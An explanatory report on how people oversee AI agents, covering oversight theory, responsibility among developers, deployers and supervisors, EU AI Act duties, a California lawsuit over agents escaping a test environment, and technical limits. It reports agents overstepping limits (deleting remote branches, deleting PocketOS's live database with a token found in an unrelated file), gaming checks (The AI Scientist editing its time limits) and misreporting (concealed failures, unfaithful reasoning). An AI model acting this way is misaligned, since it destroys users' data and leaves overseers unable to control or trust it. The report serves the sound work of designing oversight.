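# How people and AI agents share the work of oversight

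## What overseeing an AI agent involves

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through tools, such as running code, sending messages or changing files. Inside most agents a large language model turns a person's request into steps, and a layer of ordinary software carries those steps out on real files, websites and accounts. Each single action that the agent requests through a tool is a tool call. A chatbot gives an answer and leaves the person to act on it. An agent does the acting too, which leaves more room for it to misread what its user wants, a risk that Anthropic, in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), ties directly to the reduced human oversight under which agents work. (Anthropic develops the Claude models.)

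Human oversight is how people limit, follow, correct or stop what an AI system does. The working definition in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) is somewhat narrower. It describes oversight as a deliberate human activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. Because the activity is deliberate, somebody has to hold the job, with training for it and a place in an organisation. Their work is judged by whether harm becomes rarer and milder.

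The supervisor, the person whose job is to oversee an AI agent, is often its user. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents ask their users for approval as they go, so users end up overseeing a system they are also trying to get work out of. Oversight also involves the developer, the organisation that builds the model or the agent, and the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work.

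### One small task from start to finish

Programmers who share a code repository usually work on branches, which are separate lines of work where someone can build a feature without disturbing everyone else. Old branches accumulate, both local ones (on one programmer's machine) and remote ones (on a server the whole team uses).

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes a case adapted from the company's internal log of incidents with its coding agent. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match their names, and issued a command to delete the matches. The user may have meant only local branches.

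The user and the deployer could both have acted well before the agent ran the delete command. The user could have asked the agent to delete only local branches that had already been merged into the main code. The deployer could have given the agent an account without permission to delete anything on the server, a protection that holds even when the request is sloppy.

The next chance to intervene was at the planning stage. To turn "old branches" into a command, the model had to decide what counted as old and whether to include branches on the server. A supervisor who saw those choices in writing could have corrected them with one sentence. Trail of Bits' *git-cleanup*, a published set of instructions for the same coding agent, illustrates a careful plan. It covers local branches and has the agent sort them into merged, superseded and active work before deleting anything.

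The tool calls that followed carried very different risks. Listing branches and building the pattern change nothing, although the pattern determines which branches will be deleted. Only the deletion does damage, so an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse one action, would have been most useful just before it. Someone watching the screen could also have interrupted the agent between the listing and the deletion, though that gap may last only seconds.

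After the deletion, the supervisor could still see which branches were gone by reading the activity log, which records the agent's actions and their results. The team could restore the work if a colleague had a copy. Otherwise, the deletion was an irreversible action, meaning one whose effects people cannot undo, or can undo only with great difficulty.

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, say people can intervene at these same stages: before delegation, at the plan, during execution and at the output. They also explain why a case like this is hard to catch. Users delegate to an agent both the actions and the discretion to decide how to pursue the goal. The commands here could all have run as written, and a supervisor who checked only for error messages would then have missed the mistake, which lay in how the model interpreted the request.

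### In the loop and on the loop

"Human in the loop" is the usual name for keeping a person involved. Mitchell and colleagues trace the term to three fields, each of which gives the person a different role. In aviation, the person is there to prevent harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the person authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning, the person gives feedback from which a model learns.

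In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) replace the spatial picture with a causal test, which asks whether the system would still produce its decision without the person. It would not if the person is in the loop, because they must decide before the action takes effect. Baum and Laux compare this person to a gate. They compare a person on the loop to a switch, because the agent acts by default and would still produce its decision without them, though they watch and can step in.

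Approval and veto lead to different results when the supervisor is away. Suppose an agent is about to delete some branches while its supervisor is at lunch. If it has to wait for approval, the branches are still there an hour later. If it gives notice that it will delete them in thirty seconds unless someone objects, they are gone. This example supports Baum and Laux's argument that the person's role changes in kind between approval and veto. They object to a widely used scale of automation that puts the two on neighbouring levels, five and six, as though veto were only slightly more automated.

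The test does not measure whether the person is paying attention. A mandatory sign-off remains a gate "however routine", so a user who approves everything unread is fully in the loop. This is a good reason to distrust any claim of safety that rests only on the phrase "in the loop", since the phrase does not describe how well the person supervises.

Baum and Laux also widen the idea of being on the loop, which classically means watching a system in real time. A person may instead review logs every day or week, which is too late to stop the logged actions but can change how the system behaves next time. Or the person may set limits in advance and revise them with experience. Baum and Laux suggest that such limits may remain workable for agents that act too fast for anyone to follow, though they leave the full argument for later work. One supervisor can combine several kinds of oversight, such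 as approving each deletion, glancing at the test runs, and relying on a list of forbidden commands written last month.

In practice, people reserve the approval gate for certain actions. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examines a public collection of agent loops, which are specifications that let a coding agent keep working without step-by-step prompts. Of these loops, 36 percent include human approval, mostly for actions that are destructive, touch a live system, involve money or reach outside the organisation. The figure is a share of loops, so it does not measure what share of individual actions a person approves.

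### Why a chain of actions is harder to oversee than a prediction

Much of the older thinking about oversight focused on checking a single output. Gaube and colleagues use the example of a tool that reads a CT scan of the head and gives a probability of bleeding. The radiologist checks that one result against the same scan and agrees or overrules it. Where a radiologist reviews each result, a wrong score does no harm until somebody acts on it.

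An agent's work is harder to oversee. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that produce a large volume of intermediate actions and outputs faster than supervisors can meaningfully review them. These actions also take effect as the agent works, so by the time there is a final output to inspect, the agent has already changed files and sent messages.

Errors also carry forward. Once the agent in the branch example had taken "branches" to mean those on the server, everything it did next was reasonable given that reading. Small error rates also add up over a long task. If slips were independent, an agent that gets each step right 99 times in 100 would complete a fifty-step task without a slip only about 60 times in 100. Real agents catch some of their own mistakes, so this figure is only an illustration. Still, a supervisor who checks a few steps and finds them sound has learned less about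 the whole task than it seems.

An agent's output may look right even when the agent reached it the wrong way. Passi and Singh describe a case involving The AI Scientist, a system Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. The testers had set time limits on experiments. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments faster. Someone who read only the finished result could easily have missed this. The supervisor cannot rely on the agent's own account either, since, as Mitchell and colleagues note, agents sometimes give reasoning that does not match what drove their actions, or conceal failures in their reports.

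However, people can check a chain of actions at many points, whereas they can check a prediction at only one. Many of the steps are also harmless or easy to reverse. The difficulty is finding the few that are worth a person's time.

### What an effective supervisor needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They identify four conditions a person must meet to do this reliably, and they count the person's oversight as effective if and only if all four are met.

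The first is causal power, which means the person can establish a "sufficient causal connection to the relevant aspect of the world". Someone who can only watch lacks this power, as does someone who has only what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work. A cancel button that appears after the server has processed the deletion is also a pseudo-option.

Epistemic access means "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". The supervisor has to understand roughly what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would do. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary. A user lacks epistemic access if they see the delete command but cannot tell that its pattern also covers a colleague's unfinished feature. They can approve or block the command, but they have no basis for deciding which to do.

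Sterz and colleagues use "self-control" to mean that a person can decide on any course of action open to them and follow through. Lack of sleep can take this away, and so can the job itself. They imagine someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person's mind wanders. Answering the fortieth approval prompt of an afternoon may have a similar effect. Telling the supervisor to try harder would not help much in either case.

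Finally, the person needs "intentions that are fitting for their role", which here means wanting to reduce risk while giving other interests their due. A person can fail this condition through malice, weak motivation or competing interests. Sterz and colleagues warn of role conflicts when the same person uses a system and oversees it. With AI agents, one person usually does both, so the user who must decide whether to halt the clean-up is also the person who wanted it finished.

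On this account, meeting the first three conditions makes a supervisor morally responsible, so one without power or knowledge is not morally responsible for the risk they failed to stop. The account is based on conceptual analysis, not experiments. Words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" are deliberately vague because effectiveness comes in degrees and a prototype needs less of it than a payment system, but that leaves open how much is enough. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues adopt the same four conditions in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 expert seminar. Langer also co-wrote the 2024 paper, so this is weaker support than a fully independent group would give. The conditions are still useful for identifying how oversight can fail while a person is formally in charge.

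### What programmers do when they supervise agents

There is little direct evidence on how people oversee agents in practice. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced programmers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All used coding agents for their work at least weekly, and 12 used them daily. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' employer. The researchers had not planned this, but programmers elsewhere were reluctant to talk, partly because of confidentiality agreements.

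From the interviews Dhanorkar and colleagues drew four forms of oversight work. The last column applies each to the branch task.

| Form of oversight work | What the person does | In the branch example |
|---|---|---|
| Control set beforehand ("a priori control") | Configures the agent, sets boundaries and supplies standing instructions before handing over a task | Forbids deletion on the server |
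| Joint planning ("co-planning") | Works out goals and steps with the agent before it starts, often splitting the task into small pieces | Agrees on what "old" means and which branches to keep |
| Real-time monitoring | Observes the agent at work and pauses or stops it if needed | Sees remote branches in the list and interrupts |
| Review afterwards ("post hoc review") | Checks and corrects the output, or prompts the agent to fix it | Compares the deleted branches with the ones that should have gone |

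The boundaries between the categories are partly the researchers' own. They asked what people did before, during and after an agent's run, and they call the resulting structure an organising device. They disagreed at first over whether the two kinds of preparation were one category, then kept them separate because configuring an agent differs from actively steering it. The table does show that these programmers did a good part of their oversight before the agent had done anything. They talked most about reviewing the work afterwards, including the shortcuts they took.

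Real-time monitoring was rare. Most participants never deliberately looked at the agent's reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working out what to do, and those who looked tended to skim. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the tasks were small. For production software, participants mostly gave agents small, well-defined tasks, which one participant said took a "few dozen seconds to a minute". With so little time to watch, a glance or a check of the result seemed enough.

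That is a hypothesis, and the interviews do not settle it. Some participants let agents run for 15 to 25 minutes, but some of those runs were on prototypes, which they were willing to check less closely anyway. People may not want to watch closely, however long the run is. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a separate survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, in which 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones and another 2 wanted them only when something risky or unexpected came up.

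Agents' runs have also become much longer since the summer of 2025. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that its coding agent's longest uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. A customer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* started an agent at 10 p.m. and it worked until 5 a.m. This is one anecdote on a vendor's page, but short tasks cannot explain why nobody watches a run like that. Dhanorkar and colleagues themselves ask for studies of longer and more complex work.

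## Who is responsible for supervising an agent

People are responsible for what an agent does, even when it works overnight with nobody watching. This responsibility includes three duties that are often confused but can belong to different people. Watching means following what the agent does and noticing when something goes wrong. Authority to stop means being allowed, and able, to refuse an action, pause a run or cut off the agent's access. Answering for harm comes afterwards, and can mean owing someone an explanation (answerability) or facing legal consequences such as paying compensation (liability).

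Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. An accounts clerk watches the payments, but only the IT department can cut the agent off from the company's bank account. If the agent pays a fraudster instead of a supplier, the supplier will turn to the company for the money, and the finance director will have to explain the loss to the board. Splitting the duties like this can work well, as long as the clerk can reach IT before the next payment leaves. It works badly if the clerk is also blamed for payments they couldn't stop.

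### How developers, deployers and users share the duties

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, was an early attempt to divide the duties among three main parties. The model developer trains the model and so broadly sets what it can do. The system deployer builds and runs the product around the model, including writing the model's standing instructions and connecting it to tools. The user starts the agent and gives it a goal.

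European law uses some of the same words differently. It calls the organisation that uses the system the "deployer", while Shavit and colleagues would call that organisation a user.

| Party in the invoice example | Term in Shavit and colleagues | Term in the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that trains the model | Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose AI model |
| Developer that builds the invoice agent | System deployer | Provider of an AI system |
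| Deployer, the company that pays its bills with the agent | User | Deployer |
| Supervisor, the accounts clerk | User | Person whom the deployer assigns to oversight |

The division of responsibility matters because, when several parties could have helped prevent an agent's mistake, each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case. A user who does not live in Japan asks an agent to buy what they need for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. By the time the user notices, it is too late for a refund. The model developer could have built a more reliable model, and the system deployer could have made the agent ask before buying anything. The user could have kept purchasing authority, and the airline could have insisted that a human confirm the sale.

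"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" proposes that at least one "human entity", meaning a person or an organisation, should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes, so that somebody has a reason to prevent it. It also proposes that the parties agree on baseline practices in advance, so that people can see who fell short after an accident. It suggests that the system deployer or the user should test whether the agent suits the task, and that the system deployer should give the user a record of the agent's actions and a way to shut it down at any time.

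Shavit and colleagues did not settle whether the model developer or the system deployer should answer for an agent's default behaviour, and they expected the division of responsibility to depend on the setting. More of it may fall on the doctor when a hospital uses an agent for diagnosis, but on the company when it sells the same agent to consumers as a personal diagnostic tool. They wrote when GPT-4 could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks, and they said they had no strong recommendations yet on how to structure accountability.

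An international scientific exchange on AI safety, held in Singapore in May 2026, led to ten principles for managing agents, with input from leading developers. Under Principle 10, which covers human oversight, people should make decisions at chosen points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is, because nobody can approve every action in a long chain. Developers have to build the screens and controls that people use for oversight and the mechanisms that make an agent pause and ask. They should also use an agent's track record to judge when people can approve fewer actions. Deployers choose the forms of oversight that suit their operation and decide which actions need human involvement.

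The principle gives separate duties to developers and deployers, then lists duties that the parties share. It has no separate entry for the supervisor. That seems right, because a clerk cannot build a pause into the software or decide how many invoices they receive. But the supervisor therefore depends on both the developer and the deployer having carried out their duties.

Some chains of work cross organisations. The company's invoice agent might ask a supplier's agent to resend a bill, then ask a bank's agent to make the transfer. Under Principle 10, whoever runs the orchestrator (the agent or program that hands out tasks and collects results) should keep oversight coherent along the whole chain. Here that is the company, which can record what it asked of each agent and what came back. But it probably cannot read the supplier's activity log, and it has no power to pause the supplier's agent.

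The rule settles who should watch the whole chain, but it does not give them the authority to stop every part of it. A companion principle on interrupting agents helps somewhat. It makes whoever controls the environment an agent runs in responsible for reversing the agent's effects there when necessary, and that may be the deployer, the platform or both. Shavit and colleagues had proposed that users should be able to shut down any agents that their own agent starts, but this does not cover an agent that belongs to someone else. Companies would have to agree by contract on whom to call and who must stop what. The Singapore principles leave the governance of several interacting agents unsolved.

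### What European law requires of an overseer

The most detailed legal duty of this kind is in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The article covers only "high-risk" systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its intended use falls in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Being an agent does not by itself affect this classification. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) says that the Act does not define "agent" because lawmakers chose to regulate AI systems regardless of their architecture.

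Article 14 speaks to the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person whom the deployer assigns to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and unexpected behaviour;
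- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state".

The first three abilities are about knowledge and the other two are about power, so the list roughly matches the epistemic access and causal power that Sterz and colleagues ask for.

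Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use when risks to health, safety or fundamental rights arise. Neither article specifies how many hours a week those people should have for the job.

None of these duties applies yet. In June 2026 the Council of the EU gave final approval to postponing them, partly because the technical standards meant to spell them out were late. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the listed areas and on 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products. Until then, a company that supervises a high-risk agent poorly does not breach Article 14, though it may breach other laws.

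Gardhouse and colleagues think the article fits agents badly because it presupposes that people can follow the relevant behaviour in real time and that halting or reversing an agent's actions is technically feasible. A trigger-based emergency switch works only if someone has foreseen the trigger, which is hard when an agent meets new situations. Rolling a system back requires a safe earlier state to return to, and an irreversible action may leave none.

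The point about triggers is weaker where a person presses the stop button, since people can react to things that nobody foresaw, though they still have to notice in time. The point about reversal also needs a distinction between stopping an agent and undoing what it has done. Halting an invoice agent between two payments brings it to a safe state in one sense, because no more money leaves, but it does not recover the money already sent.

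The developer of an agent often builds it on another company's model, and needs to know a good deal about how that model behaves to help overseers interpret what the agent does and recognise failures. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act does not make model developers disclose enough for this, which leaves overseers less informed as well.

They also find the law's requirements for deployers weak. A provider must design for oversight and tell the deployer which measures to take, but as they read the law, the deployer does not have to take them. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) interpret the deployer's duties more broadly. They point out that Article 26 obliges deployers to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that they use a system according to its instructions. Setting and revising an agent's rules could fall under that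 duty.

Much may therefore depend on how concretely a provider writes its instructions. "Ensure appropriate human oversight" requires almost nothing of a deployer, whereas "a trained person must confirm any change of bank details" is hard to ignore. Taking oversight seriously may also increase a deployer's legal duties. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become a provider in law, with heavier duties, and Baum and colleagues consider it an open question whether writing detailed rules for an agent could have that effect.

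### Blame without control

A company can name an overseer far more easily than it can make the overseer effective, but that person will still have had the job of preventing whatever goes wrong. Shavit and colleagues warned in 2023 that a party might end up responsible for an outcome it "could not have reasonably prevented", and cited *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), an article by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it, and this protects the system and the organisation behind it. Legal writers also use the term "liability sponge" for a person who takes on legal responsibility in this way.

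Elish's article is a set of cautionary tales and does not measure how often this happens, but the conditions for it are easy to recognise in work with agents. A clerk who must approve 300 payments a day cannot study them all, but each approval leaves a record in the clerk's name, which others can later mistake for evidence that the clerk was in control.

Baum and colleagues have a reply to this, although they mainly address a different worry, that nobody at all is responsible for what an autonomous system does. They develop the argument that Baum and Laux had left for later. Checking every action would defeat the purpose of having an agent, and the harm may already have happened by the time a harmful pattern is visible. People should therefore do much of their overseeing before the agent acts, by writing down what it is for, what it may do, which considerations it should weigh and when it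 must hand a decision back. Afterwards they compare what the agent did with these rules and revise the rules. Baum and colleagues call this anticipatory oversight, and they mean it to work alongside intervening while the agent acts.

In one example, a research-group leader has an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour. The agent keeps declining a student's requests for meetings, each time because something else is more urgent, until the student no longer has any supervision. Each refusal might look reasonable on its own. The leader neither saw nor foresaw the refusals, so on many accounts of responsibility, the leader is not responsible for them.

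Baum and colleagues disagree, because the leader's role brings an obligation to guard against harms of this type. Once the leader has delegated the correspondence, they meet that obligation by setting and maintaining the agent's rules. The student can therefore demand an explanation from the leader. The leader might justify what happened by showing that the rules were adequate and the refusals correct, or offer an excuse by conceding that the rules had a gap but showing that they could not reasonably have known about it. The leader is open to blame only if both the justification and the excuse fail.

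The leader owes this explanation even if they did everything right, which is why Baum and colleagues call the answerability "strict". They consider an objection from the philosopher David Shoemaker, who argues that a person is answerable for a harm only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. If the harm was unforeseeable, they had no such opportunity. Their co-author Maximilian Kiener replies that the opportunity can come earlier, when a person takes precautions against that type of harm. The group leader had this opportunity every time they revised the agent's rules.

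This partly weakens Elish's objection, because owing an explanation is a lighter burden than taking the blame. But the protection works only if organisations keep explanation separate from blame, and a manager looking for someone to blame may not. The argument also depends on the answerable person having had a real chance to take precautions. A clerk who inherits an agent that somebody else configured had no such chance, so by the same reasoning the explanation should come from whoever wrote the rules or decided to use the agent.

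The account does extend responsibility upwards to the provider, who must answer if the rules were sound but the software failed to keep the agent within them. The person who set the rules may also be answerable. Baum and colleagues see no need to divide the responsibility into shares, since each party can owe a full explanation.

The paper leaves open who pays. Its analysis covers one person overseeing one or more agents. According to the paper, extending it to several people who share oversight, or to an institution as overseer, would need further work. That is a serious gap, because most agents at work belong to companies.

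Baum and colleagues also acknowledge that a company could write rules and keep inspection records without changing anything, creating an illusion of control. They conclude that a company should put off using a high-risk agent if people cannot genuinely oversee it. This is a demanding conclusion, because they think current agents generally fall short of what their account requires.

### The people around the supervisor

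On this account, oversight depends largely on relations between people. The student can hold the group leader to account only if the university recognises a student's right to ask and the student has the means to pursue it. The leader needs time to read what the agent has done, and may also have to write rules required by an employer's data policy or a funder's confidentiality clause.

An accounts clerk who supervises an agent also relies on other people. A supplier who knows whom to call may report a missing payment days before anyone reads the log. A colleague in purchasing may know that a supplier really has changed banks. The clerk is more likely to stop a doubtful payment if the last person who did so did not get into trouble for the delay. None of these people needs "oversight" in their job title, and a company that looks only at the clerk's screen and stop button will miss how much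 they contribute.

When customers, suppliers or students can question an organisation directly, it is also harder for the organisation to let one employee become the crumple zone and answer for everything.

### California's case against OpenAI

A lawsuit in California will test how far a developer is responsible for its own agents. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 after agents the company was testing broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

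Bonta's allegations concern all three parts of responsibility: watching, the power to stop, and answerability. He says that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped their test environment, and that it learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face reported it. He says the company has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses it of refusing to give investigators detailed information about the incidents.

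Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the practices he considers risky. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri added that since the incident OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on Bonta's allegations.

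The complaint lists as defendants two OpenAI organisations and up to 100 others not yet named. It does not single out an engineer who should have been watching that weekend or that night. The case is the reverse of a moral crumple zone, because the state brought it against the organisation that chose the models, the test environment and the monitoring.

The case is also fairly simple in one important respect, because OpenAI built the models, ran the agents and was supposed to supervise them, so there was no customer to share the duties with. A ruling may clarify a lot about a developer's duties to the public while it tests agents, but much less about the duties of an accounting firm that buys one. Bonta also argues for fault, on the grounds that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". Under strict answerability, OpenAI would owe an explanation even if nobody could have foreseen the attack,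 but that is a moral claim and would not by itself entitle California to penalties.

### An agent that pays invoices

The invoice agent shows how the duties might fit together in an ordinary company. It reads suppliers' invoices, compares them with the company's purchase orders and pays those that match. Article 14 would probably not apply to it. Nannini and colleagues treat agents that process invoices and trigger payments as high-risk only if they also assess creditworthiness. Data-protection law still applies to personal details in the invoices, but the company would have to decide for itself to arrange most of the oversight.

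The finance director should set the agent's limits, because they can weigh the harm from delays against the harm from wrong payments and can change how the office works. If the agent handles 300 invoices a day and a clerk needs three minutes to check each one, checking them all would take 15 hours, so the director has to choose which ones to check. The director might require approval for payments above €5,000, for a supplier's first payment and for any change of bank details. If these rules cover 30 invoices a day, the checks take an hour and a half. The developer has to make sure that the agent cannot pay these invoices without approval.

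The clerk who approves should not be the person who ordered the goods and wants them quickly. The clerk needs to see the invoice, the order, and the old and new bank details together. Shavit and colleagues hold the system deployer, here the developer of the invoice agent, responsible for ensuring that a person understands what they are approving.

Several people should be able to stop an agent that pays invoices. The clerk can pause all payments. An IT administrator can withdraw the agent's access to the bank, which works even if the pause button fails. The agent can then still read and sort invoices. After either step, somebody has to check for half-finished work, such as an invoice that the agent marked as paid although the transfer never went out. Recovering money that has already been sent is a separate job, and the clerk should have the bank's fraud number to hand.

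The arrangement might look like this. The times are illustrative and would change with the number of invoices.

| Person | Duty | Time | Training | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance director | Sets limits and reviews how they work | Two hours a month, and more after an error | What the agent does badly and how payment fraud works | Change the limits, add staff, suspend the agent |
| Accounts clerk | Approves exceptions and watches for odd payments | An hour and a half a day without other work | Reading orders, spotting false bank details, practice in pausing the agent | Refuse or pause without asking a manager |
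| IT administrator | Cuts off access to the bank | On call whenever the agent can pay | Regular practice in withdrawing access | Act on the clerk's word alone |
| Developer's support team | Fixes failures of the limits and warns customers | On call during the same hours | How the limits work and how they can fail | Halt the service for this customer under the contract |

Suppose a fraudster, posing as a supplier, sends new bank details and the agent pays €12,000 into the wrong account. If the director never required approval for changes to bank details, the director is responsible and would have little excuse, because this type of fraud is well known. If the director did require approval and the software paid anyway, the developer is responsible, but the director still owes the supplier an explanation of why the company relied on that software.

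If the clerk approved the payment, the company should examine the working conditions before judging the clerk. A clerk who had three minutes to review the payment, saw both account numbers and approved it anyway may deserve some blame. If a colleague was off sick, 200 approvals were waiting and the screen showed only the new number, the director and the developer are mainly responsible for the failure. Everyone may also have acted reasonably, for instance if the clerk rang the supplier but the fraudster had taken over the telephone line as well. In that case nobody would deserve blame, though the director would still owe the supplier an explanation.

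Who bears the €12,000 loss is a separate question. The company will usually still owe the supplier, because it paid somebody else. Its contracts and national law determine whether it can recover the money from the developer, the bank or an insurer, so it should agree what it can with the developer before the agent makes its first payment.

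## Limits set before an agent starts work

Before an invoice agent starts work, a finance director might decide that it may not pay a new supplier without approval. Dhanorkar and colleagues call this sort of preparation a priori control. Some limits are only text that the model reads. Ordinary software enforces others, so they hold even if the model misunderstands its task. This difference mattered a great deal at PocketOS, a small company, in April 2026.

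### What each limit prevents and what it costs

The easiest limit to set is a standing instruction, which the agent reads at the start of every task. "Ask before you delete anything on the server" would probably have saved the branches in the clean-up example. An instruction can also cover unforeseen situations, because the agent can apply the instruction's purpose to a new case. But the agent may misread an instruction or fail to follow it, and then nothing else prevents the action. People also have to keep instructions up to date, and a long file of them can make an agent look safer than it is.

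Software can check each tool call against a list of allowed and forbidden actions before the call runs. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users can write rules that let certain shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without an approval prompt. Organisations can also list actions that Claude Code's automated reviewer should never approve. A short list of allowed actions causes frequent interruptions, and a list of forbidden actions covers only those somebody thought to include. Lists are also poorly suited to actions whose risk depends on context. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the example of uploading code, which is routine if the destination is the team's private repository but a leak if it is a public one.

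A program presents credentials, such as a password or an access token (a long string of characters), to show that it may use a service. A narrow credential works only for what the task requires, and a short-lived one soon expires. If the invoice agent's token lets it read purchase orders but not change them, the purchasing system will refuse a change whatever the agent's reasons for attempting it. However, somebody has to work out what each task needs, and if they get it wrong, the agent may stop halfway through a job. This is one reason people hand over broad credentials that last for months. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says long-lived keys are often the fastest way to get a prototype running, but warns that people leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs.

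An agent can also have its own identity. If it logs in to the bank as the accounts clerk, the bank's records will show that the clerk made every payment. If it has a separate account, an investigator can tell which payments it made, and the IT administrator can cut it off without locking out the clerk. A separate identity prevents little by itself, but it lets the administrator give the agent narrow permissions. The organization also has more accounts to create, review and close. Consumer services may be unable to distinguish an agent from the customer whose password it uses.

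A sandbox is a closed environment that restricts what an agent can reach. Without one, an agent that runs under a programmer's own account on a laptop can reach almost everything the programmer can. A sandbox might hold a copy of the project's files and some invented test data, with no connection to the live system, so the agent's mistakes don't hurt anybody. But useful work often needs something outside the sandbox, and every connection that people open for convenience gives the agent another way to do damage.

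Backups let people recover what an agent deletes, as long as the agent's credentials do not work where the backups are stored. They take up storage, and people need some practice restoring them. Restoring a backup does not recover changes made since the last copy, and backups cannot undo an email that has already been sent.

For irreversible actions, a deployer can require a delay, a second person's approval, or confirmation through a channel the agent cannot use, such as a text message. A delay makes a deletion reversible for a day or two, but it also slows legitimate work and keeps personal data around after somebody has asked for its removal. An agent's actions can also harm people who never agreed to use one. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that went beyond its user's request in an Australian gym's booking system.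 The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live production database. The founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. He was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

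The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential that did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, without knowing that it could also delete storage. Railway's servers accepted the request and deleted the volume and its attached backups in nine seconds.

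On Saturday morning, people came to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy of its data, and Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reported that Railway recovered the data on Sunday, about 30 minutes after its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacted Crane. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* mentions a three-month gap that remained afterwards, but Railway says the customer has all its data back. The Deep Dive also reported that neither Anthropic nor Cursor had made a public statement.

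Mahmoud Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, gave the company's fuller response in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He explained that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the older route that the agent used had no such delay. Railway has since added a delay there. The company also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, which made the recovery possible.

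| What happened | Limit that could have stopped it | What was in place |
|---|---|---|
| The agent set about deleting storage without being asked | A standing instruction to ask first | Written rules against destructive commands, which the agent did not follow |
| It found a token in an unrelated file | A sandbox holding only the files for the task, or a token that had expired | A long-lived token in a file the agent could read |
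| The token worked on the live system | A token valid only for staging | A token for the whole account |
| Railway deleted the volume at once | A delay, or a confirmation outside the agent's reach | A 48-hour delay on Railway's website and command-line tool, but not on the older route the agent used |
| The attached backups disappeared | Backups stored elsewhere | Railway's copies at another site, which Crane did not know about |

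Of these limits, only the written rules depended on the model. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it quoted a rule it had broken. The rule is more informative than the agent's account of itself, which Crane calls a confession. It forbade destructive commands in git, the program that manages code repositories, unless the user requested them, so taken literally it did not cover deleting a storage volume. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", and that enforcement has to be built into the services an agent connects to.

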